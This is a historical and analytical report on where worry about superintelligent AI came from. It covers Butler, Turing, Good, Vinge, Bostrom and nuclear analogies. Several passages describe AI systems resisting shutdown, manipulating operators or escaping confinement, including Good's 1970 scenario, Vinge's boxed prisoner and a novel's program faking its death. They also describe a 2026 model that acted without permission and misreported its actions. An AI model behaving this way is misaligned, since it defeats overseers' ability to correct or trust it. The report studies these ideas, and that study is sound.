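# Origins of concern about superintelligent AI, and the historical analogies used to frame it

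## The terms: superintelligence, existential risk and historical analogy

Concern about superintelligent AI is the worry that people will build machines far more capable than themselves, fail to control them, and as a result lose control of the world or die. Writers have voiced it in some form since the nineteenth century, for most of that time in novels, essays and occasional remarks by mathematicians. Since about 2000, scholars have studied it alongside nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and climate change.

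This report covers where concern about superintelligent AI came from and what the historical precedents show. The first question includes who first had the concern, on what grounds, and how it came to be listed alongside nuclear war. As for precedents, nobody has encountered a superintelligence, so people who argue about one turn to cases they know, such as the atomic bomb, the ozone hole, the crash of 2008, or a scare that came to nothing. People cite some of these cases to raise alarm and others to reassure, and it is often unclear whether they bear on AI at all. Neither question can be answered well until the main terms are defined, because several of them are used very loosely.

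### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people do. A pocket calculator isn't general, because it beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. More precise definitions differ. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sets a lower bar, a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), notes that the term was once used only in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted.

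A claim about AGI is easy to misunderstand without knowing which definition the speaker has in mind. When OpenAI presented its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the era of AGI. The same day ARC Prize, a foundation, wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, though the model had just set a record on its intelligence test. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), an opinion piece, sensibly distinguishes two meanings of the term. Some speakers mean a system that does well-specified tasks under human supervision, and others mean one that an employer could trust to work unsupervised. Brockman probably had the supervised kind in mind, while people who deny that AGI has arrived are usually thinking of the unsupervised kind, or of something beyond it.

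*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human intelligence as the standard for AI. It argues that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities shaped by constraints and selective pressures, so there is no reason to expect the most capable machines to have the same mix of abilities, or to measure them against it. This is a fair objection to treating AGI as the endpoint, but it does less to weaken the concern about control, which requires only that machines outperform people in areas such as planning, research and persuasion.

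A superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. The definition comes from Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) note in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that he deliberately left open how anyone would build one. An earlier version of the idea is I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine". Good argued in 1965 that such a machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway gain in ability.

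Genewein and colleagues set a very high bar for superintelligence. It would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't win by building a superintelligence first. This definition excludes AlphaGo, which surpassed people only at the board game Go. Genewein and colleagues also insist that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, because it would still be bound by physical law and the limits of computation.

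Since September 2026 the word has had a second meaning in the United States. On the 29th President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, and federal agencies must now use the new term. According to the definition clause, printed in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* (2026), the new term for now covers exactly what "artificial intelligence" covers in existing federal law: machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. This includes spam filters, so a system can carry the label without meeting Bostrom's description. About a month later, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX used the new term on their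 earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept the old one.

### The control problem

The control problem is how to keep a machine that is more capable than its makers acting as they intend. The same difficulty can arise on a small scale with ordinary software. Suppose a company puts software in charge of its telephone help line and instructs it to make the average call as short as possible. The software cuts callers off, because that shortens calls more than anything else. The software is working as instructed, but the managers wanted customers' problems solved and gave it a goal that was easier to measure.

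They will also soon notice and change the instruction. The worry is that with a superintelligence, changing the instruction might fail. Bostrom's example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. In Burden and colleagues' retelling, the machine turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and has a reason to stop its overseers from interfering, because interference means fewer paperclips. More precise instructions do not obviously help. A machine told to make one million paperclips and then shut down can never be fully certain of its count, so it has a reason to keep recounting and to use ever more of the planet to do so.

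An off switch can create its own problems. The usual model in this literature is an agent that gives every outcome a score, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected score. Nate Soares and others asked what score such an agent should give to its own shutdown. If the score is too low, the agent resists the switch. If it is too high, the agent has a reason to behave so badly that its overseers press the switch. If the score leaves the agent indifferent, the agent has a reason to take large gambles, because it can force a shutdown whenever one fails. These problems depend on the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. As Burden and colleagues point out, people do not obviously choose by maximising anything, and a generally intelligent machine might not either.

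Researchers call an AI system "aligned" if it behaves according to the values of some person or institution, or of humanity as a whole. Nobody claims to have achieved this for a superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, acknowledged in September 2026 that his company still has no plan for getting a superintelligence to share its makers' values, Infobae reports. Less capable systems already show milder failures to do what their makers intended. The same month, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that in tests sometimes went ahead without the user's permission and did not always give a good account of what it had done.

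### Disasters with survivors and disasters without

A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, would be a global catastrophe, while one that left no survivors would be an existential catastrophe. Much of the argument about AI depends on this distinction.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. In *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), Beard, Rees and colleagues require any one of three criteria: a sudden, widespread disaster that governments and companies cannot control; significant worldwide harm, such as a large and sudden fall in population; or the failure of critical global systems. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom arrived at this category in *Existential Risks* (2002) by sorting dangers according to how many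 people they affect and whether those people can recover.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity belongs in the same category as damage to the ozone layer. The Black Death supports this classification. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) puts its toll at up to 200 million, including around 60 per cent of Europe's population. If that is anywhere near right, the plague killed well over a tenth of everyone then alive, and humanity recovered. A modern pandemic on that scale could still become existential if civilisation collapsed afterwards and never recovered, while a pandemic that left no survivors would be existential in itself.

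The second half of the definition creates awkward cases. If machines took control and kept people alive, comfortable and permanently powerless, that could well be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, even though nobody had died. Émile Torres, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), found that most authors use the term more narrowly, for the death of the whole species. Beard and colleagues suggest it might be best to distinguish extinction risk from existential risk. That seems wise, partly because anyone can recognise an extinction, whereas lost "potential" depends on some view of which futures are worth having.

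*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, also objects on moral grounds that Bostrom's scheme by definition excludes genocide from existential risk, since genocide destroys one people and not the species, and puts suffering on a planetary scale in a lesser category. Bostrom had written that a risk can be endurable without being acceptable or minor. His categories sort disasters by whether anyone is left to recover. They would make a poor ranking of evils, and the objection is fair against people who use them that way.

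The last box is treated separately because trial and error cannot work there. Societies learned to live with epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by suffering them repeatedly, but no one would survive an extinction to learn from it. Assessments of such a risk also depend on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people had to decide on the knowledge they had. The feared ignition is an extreme example of a tail risk, an outcome with a low probability and very severe consequences.

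### How extinction became a scientific idea

Human extinction had to become something scientists could discuss before anyone could list AI among its causes, and that took a surprisingly long time. In *Existential risk and human extinction*, an academic article, Moynihan (2020) points out that in very old tales of the end of the world, something of value always remains, because gods survive, souls live on, or the cycle begins again. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing but also held that time makes good every loss. Even in the seventeenth century, when learned Europeans came to accept that suns and planets could perish, they assumed that whatever vanished here would grow again elsewhere. Moynihan traces this confidence to faith in a moral cosmos and to the principle of plenitude, roughly the belief that nature leaves no real possibility permanently unfilled.

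Fossils did much to show that species could die out. In the 1740s reports of enormous bones from Siberia and America puzzled naturalists, who began to ask whether the animals still lived anywhere. By 1800 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species. Geologists meanwhile extended the Earth's known past far beyond human memory, into what later writers call deep time, and for most of that past there were no people. If other species could vanish while the rest of nature continued, so could humans. In 1778 the naturalist Buffon calculated when the Earth would become permanently uninhabitable. Probability theory supplied a way to reason about disasters that no one had witnessed, and in 1773 the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the likelihood that a comet would hit the Earth. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) was the first proper depiction of human extinction,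 in which a plague kills off humanity but the rest of nature survives.

Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, add slower changes, such as the spread of atheism and a growing awareness that humans do not differ in kind from other animals. Scholars begin this history at different points, and Torres (2024), in *Human Extinction*, begins with the earliest Greek philosophers. For most of the nineteenth century, even people who accepted that extinction was possible did not think it pressing. Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859) if anything reassured people, because many readers thought evolution guaranteed progress.

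The atomic bomb made the possibility of human extinction a matter of policy. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned in a joint manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". Earlier writers had imagined humanity destroying itself, as the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky did in 1844 with overpopulation as the cause, but now governments had the means to do it. People already knew from fossils that species can die out, and the bomb showed them that they could build something that would end their own. A machine beyond its makers' control is the same kind of danger, which is why concern about AI owes more to the bomb than to natural threats such as comets.

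### Arguing from a known case to an unknown one

A historical analogy uses a past case that people know fairly well, the source case, to draw a conclusion about one they know less well, the target case. In an example from Bostrom's paper, the source case is nuclear weapons and the target case is advanced nanotechnology in the form of self-copying robots the size of bacteria. People predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway, so he argues that foreseeing an arms race in nanotechnology does not guarantee that it will be prevented.

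He also names a disanalogy, a difference between source and target that weakens the inference from one to the other. Producing nuclear weapons takes rare radioactive isotopes and large plants that are easy to identify. Nanotechnology would need neither, so it could prove much harder to regulate. This difference undermines any hopeful lesson from the regulation of nuclear material, but it does not affect the gloomy lesson about arms races. A disanalogy counts against a particular conclusion, and the same two cases may still support another.

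The example also introduces terms that recur in discussions of restraint. An arms race is a collective action problem, in which all parties would gain from restraint but each gains more by not restraining itself. The isotopes and the plants matter for verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Where inspectors have nothing to look for, a treaty or a moratorium (an agreed temporary halt to an activity) depends on trust.

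Not every comparison is an analogy in this sense. According to Business Today, when Trump renamed AI he told reporters that people were calling it bigger than the industrial revolution and far bigger than the internet. That comparison doesn't support any particular conclusion. Genewein and colleagues also compare AI with industrialisation, but they conclude that cheap, widely available machine thinking would become a standardised commodity with interchangeable suppliers, and that the effects would spread through jobs, education and politics. A critic can dispute that conclusion by looking at how mechanical industry developed.

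Others argue from many cases at once. A forecaster who expects AI to be manageable because new technologies usually have been is using a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to predict it. The forecast can be no more reliable than the choice of cases. A reference class for existential risk can include wars, plagues, accidents and false alarms, but no case that humanity failed to survive.

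## Early warnings that machines could take control, 1863 to 1993

The fullest guide to the early warnings is *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline covering 1863 to 1993 that Luke Muehlhauser posted on the web forum Less Wrong in March 2012 under the name lukeprog. Muehlhauser found no single inventor of the worry. The ideas changed as they passed from writer to writer, and some appeared in fiction before anyone argued for them.

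The timeline contains three ideas that people often treat as one. The first is that machines will replace humans as one species replaces another. The second is that machines will do what their makers told them to do, even when their makers meant something else. The third is that machines will improve themselves until nobody can control them.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. Machines could take over humanity's place in the world without faulty instructions and without redesigning themselves. A machine that follows a bad instruction can do great damage even if it is stupid in most other ways. Self-improvement might go well if the machines had the right aims. The remedies also differ. Clearer instructions, for example, would not stop people from gradually handing over their work to machines that do it more cheaply.

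### Succession by evolution

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who was farming sheep nearby and later became a novelist. Darwin's *Origin of Species* was less than four years old, but the comparison between evolution and technology had already appeared in print. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, finds it in an 1860 article by the botanist Asa Gray. Over the next twenty years Butler and at least two other authors wrote at length about machines that reproduce and evolve.

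Butler compared the lever, which he treated as the ancestor of all machines, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. He argued that machines had developed far faster than animals or plants, and that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection does for living things. People were giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves every day, and he thought this self-regulation would be to machines what intellect had been to humanity. He predicted that humans would eventually become the inferior race.

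In Butler's story, machines don't need to want power, because people bring about their own replacement through a series of useful improvements. People survive because the machines need them for repairs and to build the next generation. They end up like horses and dogs, kindly treated and probably better off than before. On Bostrom's definition, this could still be an existential catastrophe. Butler called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, it proved that human servitude had already begun. Extermination came later, in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots kill every human but one.

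Butler probably did not believe any of this. According to the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of his novel *Erewhon*, he enlarged the letter in 1865. He used it again in the novel, published in 1872, which describes a country whose people have destroyed their advanced machines out of fear. Some reviewers thought that he was mocking Darwin, which he denied in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872. He called the machine theory "obviously absurd" and said that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He explained that he wanted to show in the novel how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd claim plausible. His target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which drew parallels between nature and the Bible to argue that God was the author of both. In the *Preface to Second Edition*, he repeated the denial publicly and hinted at his target, a book that he accused of the "specious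 misuse of analogy".

This is strong evidence, though Butler had a reason to play the idea down, because he was writing to a famous man he feared he had offended. He also kept returning to part of the idea. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes his 1880 book, which asks why machines should not eventually become complicated enough to count as living. He seems to have been serious about that question and joking about the takeover. Gonçalves calls the 1863 letter a satire of Darwin's theory, but Butler said nothing could be further from his intention in *Erewhon* than satirizing it. If his account of the novel is right, the most famous early version of the takeover argument is a parody of arguing by analogy.

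Butler's letter is a joke, but it may still contain a good argument. The argument's weak point is selection. People choose the machines that serve them, which resembles breeding dogs more than competing with a rival species, and dogs have not taken control. The letter suggests an answer. People improve machines because they benefit from it, but more and more people spend their lives tending machines, until they can no longer do without the machines. The letter does not settle whether this kind of dependence amounts to losing control.

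### Turing's two radio talks

The mathematician Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, read *Erewhon* as a teenager. In 1951 he gave two talks on BBC radio about machines that might outthink people. The BBC broadcast one of them, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May.

In that talk Turing said that even if people could keep a more intelligent machine subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He said pigs or rats might in theory overtake people too, but nobody worries about it because they have not become much cleverer in all the time people have lived with them. He thought the danger from machines was closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

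Turing gave the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a discussion programme called *The '51 Society*. He asked listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. He predicted that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. The machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. Turing concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

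Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant his remarks about machines taking control. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the Oxford University Press blog, argues that he was making fun of both people who feared thinking machines and people who expected marvels from them. Newspapers of the time warned that computers would turn people into "degenerate serfs", and found a pilot model of Turing's own computer nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. The essay treats his mention of *Erewhon* as a sign of irony. Jack Copeland, who has written widely on Turing, called the predictions of takeover "comic-strip stuff". Another scholar, Diane Proudfoot, reads Turing's remarks as gentle mockery that was partly serious.

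The blog essay's evidence is weaker than it looks. It combines Turing's *Erewhon* reference with his remark about the pig and the rat, which come from different talks. It also reports that he called the prospect "remote" but changes his meaning by leaving out the words that follow, where he said the danger was certainly something that could cause anxiety.

Gonçalves has the better case. He finds the same argument in Turing's writings and public remarks every year from 1947 to 1951, including a 1948 technical report. Turing wrote there that it was indisputable, in theory, that some other species might supersede humans. He thought people refused to admit an intellectual rival for emotional reasons, and added that intellectuals had more to lose than others. On this reading, his jokes mocked intellectuals who guarded their own superiority, and he sincerely believed that such machines were possible.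 His friend Denis Williams, a mathematician, remembered that in Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

Gonçalves also thinks that Turing looked forward to the change, because machines that individuals owned and taught would spread power more widely. This makes Turing an odd figure in a list of warnings. He was probably serious about the forecast, but he did not ask anyone to stop or delay the work in either talk, and he ended his 1950 paper on machine intelligence by hoping that machines would compete with people in all purely intellectual fields.

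### Machines that do as they are told

The danger of obedient machines appeared in fiction before anyone set it out as a general argument. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines follow the rule "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise people who resist. They do this without malfunctioning, because almost everything people enjoy carries some risk of harm and the rule does not mention anything else that people value.

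Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Science* in 1960 that if people start a machine that acts too fast for them to intervene, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He was thinking partly of programs that learn to play games. A machine that learned war in the same way, he warned, might win on points at the expense of everything its country cared about, including national survival.

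The managers of the telephone help line could correct their mistake in time. Wiener pointed out that a machine's speed alone can make this impossible, even if the machine is no cleverer than its owners. Careful testing can expose a bad instruction before the machine does anything important, provided its designers can list its behaviour in advance. Testing works much less well for a machine that learns, because people build such machines to find moves that nobody has thought of.

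### The intelligence explosion

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped design early computers, came close to the idea of runaway self-improvement in 1948 and 1949. He asked whether an automaton, a self-operating machine, could build another one more complicated than itself. He argued that automata below a certain level of complexity would produce only simpler ones. Above that level the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and with greater potential than itself. He was discussing complexity in general, and the passages that Muehlhauser quotes contain no warning.

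I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, wrote in 1959 that once people had a machine good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would clearly follow. He predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

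Burden and colleagues reproduce the better-known version, from a paper that Good published in 1965. Laid out step by step, with its starting assumption made explicit, it goes like this:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
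4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

A critic can deny that anyone will ever build such a machine. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson insisted that no machine would write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing addressed this kind of claim in his May 1951 talk, saying he believed no such limits could be set on machines. Good has an easier reply, because his argument requires only a machine that designs well, whether or not it feels anything. He asked for more than he needed, since a machine that outclassed everyone at designing computers but was hopeless at poetry would be enough for his argument.

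Designing machines may not be a purely intellectual activity. Someone has to run experiments, make parts and find out why a prototype overheats. Even a brilliant designer has to wait for a component that takes six months to make. This is a good objection to a sudden intelligence explosion, but it has less force when the improvement is a better program for existing hardware. A machine could also direct people or other machines to do the physical work. Delays would give people more time to react, which matters a great deal for control, but they would not by themselves stop the process.

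Another problem is that a machine could design better machines than people can and still be unable to design one better than itself. Good's defenders can answer that people will, by assumption, have just built something cleverer than themselves, so a better designer should be able to do at least as well. But Good compared his machine with any one person, and building it would have taken thousands of people, working over decades and using one another's work. The machine would have to outperform all of them together. Perhaps many copies of it could, since a program can run on as many computers as its owner can afford. A machine that met DeepMind's definition of superintelligence would avoid this problem, but it would be much harder to build.

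The explosion is the weakest step, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Suppose a machine's ability starts at 100, its first redesign adds 8 points, and each later redesign adds three-quarters as much as the previous one. The gains of 8, 6, 4.5 and so on add up to 32, so the machine approaches 132 but never passes it. If each redesign instead adds one and a quarter times as much as the previous one, the machine's ability is above 2,800 after twenty redesigns.

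Good's premises are compatible with both cases, and he gives no reason in the passage to expect the second. Von Neumann at least said there was a threshold and that the outcome depended on which side of it a machine fell. A defender of Good can reply that even with shrinking gains, machines might end up far above the human level, since there is no reason to think human brains are close to the best that physics allows. That would be enough to create a control problem, but it is a different claim from the one Good called unquestionable.

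The proviso about docility is the only part of the passage that mentions control, and it looks circular. If the machine is docile enough to give honest advice about how to control it, people already have it under control, and if it isn't, they should not trust the advice. The best answer is probably that docility comes in degrees. People might use a fairly cooperative machine of modest ability to work out safeguards for the next one. They would have to check each machine's work, which gets harder as the machines improve.

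Good still hoped that the machines would help. In 1982 he noted that philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to settle the questions on which an ethical machine might depend. He did not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it for the answers. People would then have to judge those answers without knowing whether the machine was ethical.

### Switches and locked rooms

Turing had mentioned turning off the power, but in 1970 Good explained why that might not be enough, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. The machine could recommend its own operators and good pay for them, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people had to watch the "motivation" of the machines, just as they should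 with politicians.

For most of this story, the machine only gives advice, and people follow it because the advice is sound. The obvious objection is that Good assumes the machine would try to stay on. The usual reply is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, as Bostrom's later paperclip example shows. But this reply depends on the machine pursuing its goal single-mindedly, which no machine did in 1970.

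Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) added deception to the earlier warnings. Its program spreads from computer to computer, makes itself more intelligent, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. This makes the proviso that the machine be docile harder to satisfy, because a machine that behaves well may only be doing so until it is more powerful.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in 1993 that people could not keep a superintelligence confined. His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* popularised the word "singularity", which von Neumann had used in the 1950s for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast. Vinge adopted I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and wrote that the human race might become extinct if people could neither prevent the singularity nor confine it.

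In 1993, Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with only a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for ten years while the captors spent five minutes on a reply, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. However, thinking faster does not supply facts, and a prisoner with little data might spend the ten years guessing. The captors could also refuse to act on anything they did not understand. But they represent people who built a machine for its advice, and the more of that advice they refuse, the less reason they had to build it.

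### Reasons to build them anyway

Most writers who accepted the danger expected people to build the machines anyway. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) introduced an arms race as the reason. In the novel, the United States and the Soviet Union compete to build superintelligent computers, and one computer improves itself until it can take control of the planet.

Another author, Cade, argued for the same idea that year. Building a superhuman machine would take a major national effort, so the country that built it would want its help with national policy. Its leaders would get worse decisions if they restricted the machine's information, but would in effect surrender the country to it if they didn't. They would still build it, because a country guided by a superior intelligence would soon dominate the others. This is a collective action problem, and Cade expected it to end in a single worldwide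 dictatorship.

Hans Moravec, an American roboticist, argued in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that building intelligent machines was the right choice as well as the likely one. He granted that such machines threaten human existence, and that even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition. But he argued that humanity will sooner or later face other dangers, such as an unstoppable virus, a major asteroid or the expansion of the Sun. A bigger, more diverse and more competent culture can detect and survive larger disasters, and larger disasters happen less often, so a culture has a chance of surviving forever only if it grows fast enough.

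The mathematics is sound. If a culture faces a constant 1 per cent risk of destruction each century, its chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of lasting forever is zero. If growth instead halves the risk every century, the risk never reaches zero, but its total over all centuries stays small, and the chance of lasting forever is about 98 per cent.

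The argument leaves out the risk from the machines themselves, which should be weighed against the other dangers. The Sun and asteroids also give little reason to hurry. The Sun will take billions of years to expand, and giant asteroids arrive very rarely, so spending a century making machines safer would add little danger from either. The virus is a better reason for haste. Moravec was also arguing for the survival of a culture, which might not include any people.

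In his 1970 paper, Good argued that a society of machines with no conscious members would be preferable to many past human societies. He wrote that such a society would be pointless and would therefore have a utility of zero, but he thought that many human societies had scored below zero because most of their members lived in misery. In 1974, Julius Lukasiewicz was unsure whether to hope for an ultraintelligent machine or fear it. He thought that human survival might depend on building one early, but that it might also make the human race redundant.

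### Why almost nobody followed them up

In his 1970 paper, Good also proposed that someone start an association to consider the consequences of an ultraintelligent machine. He argued that the consequences would be large enough to justify this even if the chance of such a machine in the near future was small. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, but pedrochaves notes in *History of AI Risk Thought* that they had not.

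Part of the explanation is that nobody had anything to study. Burden and colleagues describe nearly all thought about human-level AI before 2000 as extremely speculative, based on neither a formal theory nor observations. Turing admitted in 1950 that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. An association founded in 1970 could have discussed Good's premises but not tested them, because no existing program came close to the abilities in question. As late as 2003, in *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". He compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, the Christian doctrine that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Burden and colleagues think his scepticism was reasonable at the time.

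Critics were also still debating whether machines could think at all. Jefferson and the Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays attacked the claim that they could, and anyone who agreed with them had no reason to ask how to control a thinking machine. In the comments under Muehlhauser's timeline, one reader complained that the list was cherry-picked because it left out all the clever people who did not believe in an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser asked for an example of such criticism from before 1993, and nobody there gave one. They may not have looked hard enough, but it is at least as likely that few sceptics had thought the idea worth refuting.

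Many of the warnings came as entertainment, so a young scientist could not easily have built a career on them. Butler wrote a satire and Turing made jokes on the radio. In a 1984 afterword to a science-fiction story by Vinge, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, worried that people would find it hard to make AI do what they want because they cannot fully express their own desires. Several of the people who took the danger most seriously also thought that rivalry or fate made the machines inevitable, so an association would have had little to recommend.

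Good's association never formed, but in 1991 a group of technological optimists who called themselves extropians started a mailing list. Its members held hundreds of discussions about superintelligence and agreed to keep the early ones private. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, later developed some of the list's ideas in public.

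## How AI joined the list of threats to human survival

In the mid-1990s, readers could find little about superintelligence beyond science fiction, Moravec's book and Vinge's essay. By 2008, Oxford University Press had published a book on global catastrophes that included a chapter on the subject, between chapters on pandemics and particle accelerators. In the years between, several authors surveyed everything they thought might wipe out humanity. They cited one another, and nearly all included AI, though the early surveys gave it very little space.

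### Leslie and Joy

In *The End of the World* (1996), the Canadian philosopher John Leslie surveyed every danger he could find, including germ warfare, ozone loss, asteroids, exploding stars and physics experiments that go wrong. Among the man-made dangers he briefly included computers, which might malfunction and start a nuclear war, or fail after people had come to depend on them. Leslie also considered the future that Moravec had welcomed, in which thinking machines replace people. His view of that future depended largely on whether the machines would be conscious.

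Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent over the next five centuries. The Wikipedia article *Global catastrophic risk* converts this to about 9 per cent a century, which is too high, because a constant risk of 7 per cent a century adds up to 30 per cent over five centuries.

He was also the best-known defender of the doomsday argument, which raises almost any such estimate. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, and that humanity will either die out soon, after 200 billion births in all, or last long enough to reach 200 trillion. Someone who gives the early end a 1 per cent chance should consider how early in history they were born. They were certain to be among the first 200 billion people if the end is near, but had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among them if humanity has a long future. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,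 raises the 1 per cent to about 91 per cent.

The calculation assumes that each person is like a random draw from everyone who will ever live, and most of the dispute is about whether this assumption makes sense. Bostrom thinks the argument may be sound in theory but that some of the conditions it needs do not hold in practice. Even if it works, it raises the probability of every cause of early extinction by the same proportion, so it gives no reason to single out AI.

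The worry reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine printed *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy cited Leslie's estimate of a 30 per cent risk of human extinction. He grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves, so that a single germ or robot, unlike a bomb, could become millions. Joy also thought that small groups could create these new dangers, because they would require little more than knowledge, unlike nuclear weapons. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

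The point about copying is strong for germs and also applies to software, since a program can copy itself in seconds onto any machine that will run it. It is weaker for robots, which need metals, factories and electricity. It also doesn't explain why intelligent machines would do harm. Joy took his explanation mostly from Moravec, who expected robots to out-compete people as one species does another, and from an argument that people would gradually come to depend on machines, much as in Butler's letter.

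### Fourth on a list of eleven

Bostrom gave a different answer in the paper that defined existential risk, in which he thanked both Leslie and Joy. The paper began as a talk in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian group that promoted nanotechnology. In a note in the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he called the written version "beefed-up".

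In the finished paper Bostrom listed eleven ways in which intelligent life on Earth could come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which everyone is living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. An engineered germ
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters
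9. Natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet
11. Runaway global warming

He ranked AI well above global warming, but he offered the order more as a basis for discussion than as a set of firm claims. The last entry also covers only warming that feeds on itself until the Earth becomes something like Venus. He left moderate warming off the list because he classed it as a disaster from which humanity could recover.

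Bostrom makes the case for the fourth entry in a single paragraph. The makers of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to destroy humanity, if its intellect gives it the power to do so. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. This is Wiener's warning about badly chosen purposes, applied to a machine too powerful to stop. It doesn't require Joy's self-copying robots or Moravec's competition between species. But it depends heavily on the assumption that the machine's intellect would give it such power, which Bostrom doesn't defend there.

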